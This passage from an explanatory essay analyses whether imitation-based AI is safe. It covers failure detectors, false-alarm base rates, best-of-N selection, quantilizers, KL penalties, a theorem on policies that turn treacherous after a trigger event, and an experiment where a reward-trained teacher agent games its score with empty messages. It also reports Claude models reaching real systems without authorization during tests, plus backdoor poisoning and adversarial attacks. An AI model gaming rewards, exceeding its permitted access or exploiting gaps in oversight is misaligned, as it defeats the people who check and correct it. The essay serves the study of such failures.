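Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people also make some of these "non-human" errors. The study therefore shows that a system can partly separate serious errors from milder ones, but does not show that it can recognize behavior no person would produce.

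### Predicting when the imitator will fail

A detector can also learn from records of the imitator's successes and failures. *SAFE* trained its detector on robots' internal features, because the features of failed attempts tended to fall in the same region even across different tasks. The detector's two versions ranked a failed attempt as more suspicious than a successful one about 82% of the time on familiar tasks and 77% to 78% of the time on new ones. Scores based on the Mahalanobis distance fell more, from 80% to 67%.

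An alarm can prevent a failure only if it comes early enough. Xu and colleagues found that one earlier method usually raised the alarm only after a successful attempt would have ended. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained their detector on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, and counted only alarms that came in time. Their score was the share of failures caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% or less. In one set of simulated tasks, the detector scored 68% on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that required a new skill. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones.

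Podolinsky and colleagues also chose alarm thresholds meant to guarantee both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target, their method reported that it could not support the guarantee. In the other runs, the false-alarm rate always stayed within the limit on familiar tasks, but on new tasks it did so in only 40% to 86% of runs. Two older methods met their limits on new tasks in at most 21% of runs.

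An error predictor needs examples of failure. The company has no examples of the imitator sending away the company's savings, so it would have to rely on this failure resembling the ones it has recorded.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an alarm is real. If a share π of outputs is dangerous, and the detector catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

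$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}$$

In their robot tests, where failures were common, they could guarantee a chance of 58% to 71% on familiar tasks. The result is very different for rare dangers, even with the much better detector assumed in the table, which catches 99% of dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| Dangerous outputs | Alarms that are real |
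|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

If one output in a million is dangerous, there are about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

Whether this is tolerable depends on the volume. At 50,000 e-mails a year, the company would get about 50 false alarms, or one a week, which the clerk could easily check. But after 20 years of false alarms, the clerk might approve the real one without looking. A large chatbot service has a harder problem. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. At the same rates, the detector would raise 2.6 million false alarms and miss 26 dangerous replies each day.

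A second detector could check only the flagged outputs. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would cut the 1,000 false alarms to one, and the pair would still catch 98% of the dangerous outputs. But if both react to unusual wording, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

The 99% figure is also hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule, the detector would have to catch about 300 dangerous outputs without a miss. If one output in a million is dangerous, collecting that many would take about 300 million outputs, so developers would have to construct most of their test cases, which may differ from real ones.

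### Failures that users do not report

A company that relies on complaints to find its imitator's mistakes may miss many of them. Potts and Sudhof examined 100,000 English-language conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, to look for failures, and it flagged 62,557 of the conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of trouble. 12% of the failures were visible, and 9% were mixed. In one common pattern, the chatbot gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

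These figures depend on the model's judgment. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with it about 94% of the time in a sample of 10,000 conversations, but two models can make the same mistake. The most common kind of invisible failure was a conversation that the user abruptly abandoned, but satisfied users also leave without saying anything. In 63% of all conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never reacted to the reply. Among the failures in longer conversations, 50% were invisible.

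Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original single messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But the users never saw these answers, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would notice the newer models' mistakes.

Most of these failures were probably errors a person could also make. Still, if users overlook even half of ordinary failures, complaints are a poor source of training examples for a detector. A company that counted every reply without a complaint as a success would train its detector to accept the mistakes users miss.

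## What happens when an imitator's outputs are optimized?

The company could also use a score to choose replies instead of blocking them. Suppose the imitator drafts 1,000 replies to each e-mail, and a second program sends the one that it predicts will please the recipient most. A reply that gives the recipient the company's savings would beat every ordinary draft, so the program sends it whenever it appears. If each draft has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being such a reply, the chance that at least one of *N* drafts is one is

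$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{N}$$

The chance that an e-mail empties the account is 0.002% with a single draft and 2% with 1,000. An imitator that sends its first draft has a 63% chance of emptying the account within a year. With 1,000 drafts per e-mail, it would probably do so on the first day. Searching over an imitator's outputs makes high-scoring errors more frequent than they are in ordinary sampling, because the search selects them.

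The benefit of more drafts grows much more slowly than this risk. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates the benefit for drafts whose quality follows a bell curve and a selector that always picks the best one. On average, the best of *N* drafts is at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations better than a typical draft. The actual average is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 drafts and 3.9 for 10,000, while the chance that a savings-giving draft appears rises from 0.2% to 18%.

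Real selectors are also imperfect. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that picking the best of *N* outputs by an imperfect score leads to reward hacking when *N* is large, meaning that outputs are chosen because of errors in the score. The paper also gives a more cautious selection rule whose results do not get worse as *N* grows.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on this kind of search. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by how useful they seem and picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. If *q* is the base distribution, the quantilizer's probabilities are

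$$\pi_f(a)=\begin{cases}q(a)/f & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } f\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When a system chooses from the top fraction *f* of a base distribution of actions, no action, and therefore no event, becomes more than 1/*f* times as probable as it was under that distribution. Taylor proved the same limit for expected cost, so choosing from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of following the base distribution.

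If the base is the human's own behavior and the human never causes a catastrophe, the quantilizer never causes one either. But if the base is a learned copy that causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *f* = 0.001 can cause one as often as once in 1,000. It reaches that rate if every catastrophic action scores in the top 0.1%.

This is worse when the demonstrator is predictable, because few human actions could rank at the top. In the late-invoice example, the imitator gave 2% probability to replies that the clerk never sends. If those replies all score higher than the clerk's, they make up 20% of the choices at *f* = 0.1 and 100% at *f* = 0.02.

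MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that each decision can raise an event's probability by some factor, and these factors multiply. Ten decisions in a row at *f* = 0.1 can make a ten-step event up to 10 billion times as probable. Applying the limit to whole plans instead of single decisions avoids this, but leaves less room to improve each decision.

### A penalty on divergence

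Developers who train language models on reward commonly use a softer restraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, gives the usual goal as finding the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(a)\right]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

where *r* is the score, *q* is now the reference model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is often a base model with some further training on example answers. Without the penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the learned score.

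The policy that solves this problem multiplies each probability in *q* by exp(*r*(*a*)/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose all replies score the same except a catastrophic one, which scores one point more and has a probability of one in a million under *q*. The optimized policy sends that reply about 2% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.05.

A quantilizer limits the factor by which any action's probability can increase, while a bound on KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of that factor. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is ln(1/*f*). The table shows how probable a one-in-a-million catastrophe can become under a quantilizer and under any policy with the same divergence.

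| Fraction kept | Divergence | Ceiling, quantilizer | Ceiling, any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |

The penalty can also fail if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Suppose one in a trillion of the base model's outputs has a score that is a million points too high. A policy that produces such an output once in 1,000 tries gains about 1,000 points on average, while diverging from the base model by only 0.02 nats. If the errors are light-tailed, a weak enough penalty lets the policy become as useful as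 desired. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

Experiments on the penalty have given mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with another model acting as judge. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar with no penalty and with four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which the reward rose steadily while the divergence climbed and scores on held-out tests fell, typically between training steps 100 and 300. It recommends a penalty strength (λ) of at least 0.001.

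Some developers have dropped the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of open reasoning models, lists several projects, including DAPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, that got strong results without it. One project found that its model stopped improving because the penalty kept it too close to the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the model being trained. After several replacements, the penalty no longer measures the distance from the original imitator.

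### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Even a policy that stays very close to the imitator can be far from the human. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a trusted coin, which stands for the human, never lands heads, while the imitator gives heads a probability of 0.05%. The divergence from the trusted coin to the imitator is 0.0005 nats, so the imitation is very good. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted coin, because the policy sometimes produces heads.

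KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distance, the inequality means that if two towns are each a mile from a third, they are at most two miles apart.

The coin shows only that the gap is possible. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about how much of it an optimizer could use. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses the universal prior, and an agent that maximizes reward while limiting its total divergence from that imitator over its whole remaining life. Let *E* be an event that has never happened before. When it happens, there is a policy that earns more than any chosen reward level *v* below the maximum, and the proof gives it a divergence of at most

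$$\big(d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,q(h))\big)\ln 2$$

nats. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, *U* is the agent's goal, *q*(*h*) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and *d* is a constant that covers the code for planning. The last of the *K* terms is hard to interpret, but *v* can be adjusted to make the product a simple number.

For any program that predicts the clerk, a second program can make the same predictions until *E* first happens and seek maximal reward from then on. If describing *E*, the goal and the planning takes Δ extra bits, the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. No record from before *E* can lower that ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions. When *E* happens, the imitator assigns reward-seeking a probability of at least 2^−Δ, even if no human would act that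 way. A policy that seeks reward with certainty then has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2.

The same weights can be harmless if the imitator's outputs are only sampled. If treacherous models have a thousandth of the weight, they lead to a theft in only about 0.1% of sampled replies. But a policy that steals the savings every time has a divergence of only 6.9 nats. With Δ = 1,000 bits, sampling would practically never produce the behavior, but making it certain would still take a divergence of only 693 nats. An allowance of 0.001 nats per token reaches 693 nats after 693,000 tokens.

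The agent can also imitate the human perfectly until *E*, using none of its allowance before then. More training data helps very little, because it only rules out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The event can simply be the arrival of a particular time step, and even a distant time step can be simple because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For the clerk's imitator, the event might be the ten-millionth e-mail.

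The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The policy is dangerous only if earning close to the maximum reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward. Nobody can run the ideal imitator, and a real network may give far less probability than the ideal imitator would to a sudden change of behavior after the ten-millionth e-mail.

Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, a simpler measure that Cohen and colleagues also consider, would not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 1% would let an agent cause a catastrophe 1% of the time, even if its base policy were a perfect copy of a human who would never cause one. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions to which the base policy gives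 zero probability.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model on reward. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model Mixtral-8x7B played the student. The agent earned between 0 and 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier rated it. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

The same Mixtral model also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. Because the researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, they built a network that kept the agent's total divergence over a conversation within a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats. They report three training runs at 20 nats and three at 10, after discarding a fourth in which the agent earned much less reward.

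The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth half a point. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, because once the conversation was empty, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages, and continuing added almost no divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty exchanges into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it could not make that switch or guarantee empty messages, but it still used nearly its whole budget to make them more likely.

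Doubling the conversation's length with the same total budget halved the divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same for the smaller budget and rose for the larger one. Behavior can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the agent that training had moved further from Mixtral.

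| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an optimized agent can always do something that the imitator does at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agents stayed close to Mixtral while moving much further from people. Their view of how rare this is remains a guess, since nobody counted such conversations.

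The experiment supports the claim that reward can amplify a simple behavior to which the imitator assigns low probability, while total divergence stays low, but it does not verify the whole theory. In the theory, near-optimal behavior is simple because "earn as much as possible" has a short description. Silence probably did earn close to the maximum here, but it is simple for other reasons. The result was also unpleasant for the student rather than catastrophic, and the conversations did not depend on any event that had never happened before.

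### A pessimistic base

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one, which uses the lowest probability that any of its kept models gives. While the correct model is kept, that probability, *q*₋(*a*), cannot exceed the human's own *p*(*a*), so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q_-)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

Any policy within a given number of nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within that number of nats of the human. If the human would never take an action, any policy that might take it is infinitely many nats from the human. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

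This removes the errors from imperfect imitation, but optimization can still produce rare human behavior. It takes at most 13.8 nats to make certain an action that the human would take one time in a million, if the models agree on its probability.

Ordinary work can also use up the budget. When two models of the clerk disagreed about the late invoice, the lower of their probabilities for each reply added up to 75%, so any reply policy has a divergence of at least −ln 0.75, or 0.29 nats. About 70 such e-mails would use up 20 nats. The agent therefore has to be able to decline to act, and ideally to ask the human. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator. An ensemble might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant model.

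*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. It draws an output from one of *k* models at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all *k* probabilities. After *R* rejections, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is then at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are. If two of three models each produce an unsafe output once in a billion times, then with *s* = 2 and *R* = 10 the chance is at most ten in a billion, however unsafe the third model is.

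Unlike the pessimistic imitator, this method does not need a model that matches the human exactly. But it usually gives no answer when the language models assign very different probabilities to the same long text, which even harmless models may do. It also accepts mistakes that all the models share. Searching over its answers would bring back the original problem, because choosing the best of *N* could multiply the risk by up to *N*.

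Any restraint based on imitation also limits what an optimizer can achieve. In the comments on a LessWrong post about Cohen, Hutter and colleagues' paper, one participant argued that past normal behavior should be a good guide to a new situation wherever past rewards are. Another replied that rewards may generalize further. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it themselves.

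A human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's 37th move, so a policy that is certain to play it diverges from human play by 9.2 nats on that move alone. A total limit of 10 nats would allow one such move, but not two. It would also allow a disastrous action of equal probability, because the divergence does not depend on whether an unusual action is brilliant or harmful. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman without being catastrophic. The reply about rewards is strongest where people can check the result before it does any harm, as in chess. It is weaker where the reward itself may be wrong, since a faulty reward that generalizes further also does more damage.

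### What reward-trained systems show about imitators

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests that their instructions described as simulated. The company concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. One might expect this behavior from training that rewards finished tasks.

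The incidents are weak evidence about pure imitators, because the models had gone through reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, and either stage, or the combination, could have produced the behavior. The incidents also do not establish that reward caused it. Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as that training went on, and adding training environments aimed at alignment made it rarer.

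It is unclear how much of the behavior was non-human, since people also explain away evidence that would force them to stop working. A fair comparison would give human security testers the same instructions and misleading setup, and count how many carried on. Running the base model through the same exercise would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of reward-based training, although a base model might fail only because it couldn't sustain the task for long enough.

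Good behavior is equally hard to interpret. If a reward-trained assistant never takes a harmful action in a test, this may be because its training penalized such actions. In that case, we can infer little from the test about an imitator that never had that training.

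## Do larger models make fewer non-human errors, or different ones?

The company could also replace its imitator with a larger one. As models grow, their non-human errors could shrink everywhere, shrink only where training data are plentiful, or move to situations that smaller models handled well. To find out which, the company would run both imitators on the same 100,000 e-mails and have clerks judge the errors. Suppose the smaller imitator makes 100 non-human errors and the larger one makes 50. The larger one's errors might fall like this:

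| Non-human errors | Smaller model | Larger: shrink everywhere | Larger: shrink where data are plentiful | Larger: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On routine mail | 80 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| On unusual mail | 20 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| On messages the smaller model handled well | – | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The total is 50 in every case, so only the breakdown can distinguish the cases. An imitator draws its replies at random, so a few errors will occur on new messages by chance. To tell chance from a real change, the company would need many replies to each message from both models.

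### Average loss is falling fast

Average loss is a total of this kind. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's published losses on its own code have fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as they did before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that such figures are in nats per token. At the recent rate of 0.156 nats a year, the probability that OpenAI's newest model gives to the next token of the code typically rises by about 17% a year.

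The record has weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set is small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 90 tokens instead of 100, a total loss of 90 nats becomes 1.0 per token instead of 0.9, even though the model predicts the code equally well.

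The sudden drop may also be due to OpenAI catching up on delayed progress. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the decline could slow again afterwards.

Base-model loss also leaves out much of what determines a deployed model's behavior. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open reasoning models with the same base-model loss have improved about half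 as fast as the best open models overall. Two models with equal loss may therefore make different non-human errors.

### Why the rarest situations may not follow

If a model's loss rises by 10 nats on one token in a million, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. OpenAI's models currently improve by that much in about 34 minutes. A new model could therefore do much worse than earlier ones in a rare situation without visibly changing the loss curve.

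A simple calculation shows how the average can improve smoothly while the rarest situations do not improve at all. Suppose the *k*th most common kind of e-mail makes up a share *c*/*k*² of the mail, where *c* is about 0.61 so that the shares add up to 1. The imitator always fails on a kind until it has seen ten examples, and never fails after that. With *n* training e-mails, it has learned every kind up to number *k*\* = √(*cn*/10), so its average failure rate is about

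$$\sum_{k>k^*}\frac{c}{k^2}\;\approx\;\frac{c}{k^*}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{10c}{n}}$$

The average failure rate falls from 0.25% after a million e-mails to 0.025% after 100 million, but the imitator still fails every time on the kinds it has not learned. If the company also uses the imitator to answer 100 times as much mail, the number of failures rises tenfold.

This is an extreme case, because real models generalize between kinds of situation, but data do seem to matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and text collections of different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Some of the gain from data came from filtering, which may also remove text about unusual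 situations. The benchmark questions were relatively easy, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handled such situations.

More data of any kind also cannot rule out a model that would change its behavior when a certain event happens for the first time. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on the simplest event yet to occur shows this.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Errors can change in character as well as number. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence:

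$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Suppose two imitators each get 10% of their replies wrong, and the company scores a right reply as 1 and a wrong one as 0. One imitator always fails on the same tenth of the e-mails. Its answers do not vary, so its incoherence is 0. The other fails one time in ten on every e-mail. Its average score on each e-mail is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09 and its incoherence is 90%.

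Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer half was more incoherent but about as accurate.

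One study compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. It grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. The larger models' remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

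Part of such a rise can come from partial success. When attempts are scored only as right or wrong, a model's incoherence on a task equals its probability of completing it. If a smaller model always fails a task and a larger one completes it half the time, incoherence rises from 0 to 50%. The researchers scored programming tasks this way, test by test. But the results by model size come from multiple-choice questions, where incoherence is less closely tied to accuracy, because a model that guesses among four options is incoherent and usually wrong.

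Their last experiment is closer to pure imitation. They trained networks of different sizes to copy a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The loss on the next token fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the networks took their own steps, the larger ones ended closer to the goal. The larger networks' errors also differed in kind, because bias shrank much faster than variance and scatter made up more of the remaining error. The program always takes the same step from the same place, so none of that scatter came from it.

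People also give different answers on different days, so an inconsistent error may still be human. The robot arm that never moved failed consistently, but in a way no person would. Whether an error is consistent does affect which safeguards work, however. When Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging would therefore remove most of a large model's scattered errors on hard questions, but not its consistent errors on easy ones. It also helps little when the first attempt is an action that nobody can undo.

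Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. Their experiments support this for the tasks they tested. But a model that hid its goal by answering correctly until it could act on that goal would have shown neither bias nor variance in these experiments. They also cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. If so, an ensemble of larger models would disagree less often when one of them is wrong.

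### Mistakes on tasks that people find easy

A mistake on a task that almost everyone can do is a good candidate for a non-human error. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger models, which had more training to follow instructions, made some mistakes that people could not reliably spot, however easy the questions were. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer, whereas later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

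The later models differed from the early ones in both size and training, so the study doesn't show that size alone caused the change. Its newest model was GPT-4, which is now far less capable than current models. In the more recent puzzle study by LeGris and colleagues, the more accurate configurations solved many more puzzles, but the match between which puzzles were hard for them and which were hard for people stayed about as weak. Three of the four configurations were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so this is stronger evidence about reasoning than about size.

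These results are consistent with the idea that larger models make fewer errors overall, but that their remaining errors are not confined to tasks people find hard. It is less clear from these results whether larger models also make new errors. Testing this would require listing the easy questions that a larger model gets wrong and a smaller one in the same family gets right, and repeating the questions enough times to rule out chance.

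### Copying people better, and knowing more than they do

Larger models can also make more human errors. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models gave worse answers because they had learned to imitate people better, including more of the false things that people write.

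This pattern has since changed, mainly because developers stopped relying on imitation alone. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI wrote that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, while the version trained on human feedback did much better. So the improvement does not show that models trained only to imitate people repeat fewer human falsehoods as they get larger.

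In other respects, larger models have become less like people. People slow down at words they do not expect. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared human reading times with language models' surprisal, which is the log loss on each word. Across five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, the larger ones predicted text better but reading times less well. In particular, the larger models underestimated how long people spend on names. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorize so much text that they can predict names that surprise a human reader.

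This is consistent with the falling loss, because loss measures how well a model predicts what writers wrote, and a writer knows which name comes next. A larger model can therefore become better at imitating writers while becoming a worse model of readers. Predicting an obscure name correctly is not an error, but it means a large imitator has combined knowledge that no single person has. If it makes a mistake while using that knowledge, there may be no person with the same knowledge to compare it with.

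A model can also become less like people by avoiding their mistakes, as the strongest models did on Studdiford and Lupyan's problems about everyday events. Lower similarity to people is therefore weak evidence of non-human errors unless the study also examines the model's wrong answers.

### Attacks on larger models

Adversarial inputs test situations that rarely occur in the training data, so they are a useful check on whether larger models make fewer errors on all kinds of input. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research organization FAR.AI, studies language models of different sizes that classify text, for example as spam or ordinary mail. An attacker adds a string to the end of each input to make the model choose the wrong label. The study found little or no benefit from size alone, but larger models gained substantially more from adversarial training.

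That pattern is consistent with errors shrinking only where there is relevant training data. Adversarial training supplies examples of attacks, and a larger model can make better use of them. Without such examples, there is little reason to expect a larger model to be better than a small one at treating a senseless string as a person would. Size didn't protect models against poisoned training text either, since about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in both small and large models.

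Bartoldson and colleagues used scaling laws to predict that, as adversarially trained image networks grow, their robustness on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. They estimate that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer show the labeled object. The gap between networks and people could therefore become small, but closing it by size alone would take an impractical amount of computation, and the prediction covers only slight alterations to tiny photographs.

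### Would a more capable imitator stay faithful?

None of these tests covers a long project in a field that is new to the imitator. In 2025, the AI alignment researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes disagreed about what would happen on such a project. Wyeth had proposed building a safe advanced AI in stages, starting from a faithful imitation of a trusted person. He relied partly on Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitation is probably safe.

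Wyeth conceded that current imitators are not faithful enough in unfamiliar situations, but argued that a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn, because people do. If AI systems never come to handle unfamiliar situations, they are much less dangerous. If some do, Wyeth saw no reason why imitators should lag far behind. Wyeth has also argued that a carefully built imitator's abilities should not outrun its values, because it gets both from the same person.

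Byrnes replied that other kinds of AI could learn to handle new situations even if imitators never do. AlphaZero mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, with nobody to imitate. Byrnes thinks imitation can capture a person at one moment, but not how the person changes over weeks and months of work. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so it can build only on the text in its context window.

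Byrnes gave the example of a network trained on the record of AlphaZero's progress in chess from a beginner's rating to 2500, a grandmaster's level. Byrnes asked whether the network, with its parameters fixed, could continue the process to 3500, far beyond any human. Wyeth agreed that a current network could not, but thought a future imitator might if it had access to a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero did. Another participant, Gwern, described how a language model could in principle write out possible moves, evaluate the positions and learn from the results.

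Byrnes objected that an imitator with a separate system for learning on the job would no longer be a pure imitator. Suppose a program first copies people who play Pac-Man while being kind to the ghosts, and then learns to raise its score. It will soon stop being kind to the ghosts. Wyeth answered that the imitator should learn only in the way the person would, so the score would never become its goal. Wyeth later accepted that this requires starting with a good method of continual learning, which imitation would then adjust to match the person. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the available methods included one that matched how the person learns.

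Whether anyone can build such a system in practice remains in dispute. Byrnes's objection fits current practice well, since developers already add reward-based training to their imitators. Wyeth's reply depends on a method that does not yet exist, but Byrnes has not shown that such a method is impossible. Recent breakthroughs by AI models in mathematics do not settle the question, because those models were also trained with reinforcement learning.

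Byrnes later suggested a more direct test. Researchers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject and ask questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail however long it reasoned, because it would have to make sense of the whole subject again for every token it wrote. A person with the same books would understand more each week. Another researcher replied that the model could write itself clearer explanations and build on those. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. Running it with models of several sizes would show whether larger models make fewer errors in unfamiliar work or only make them later in the project.
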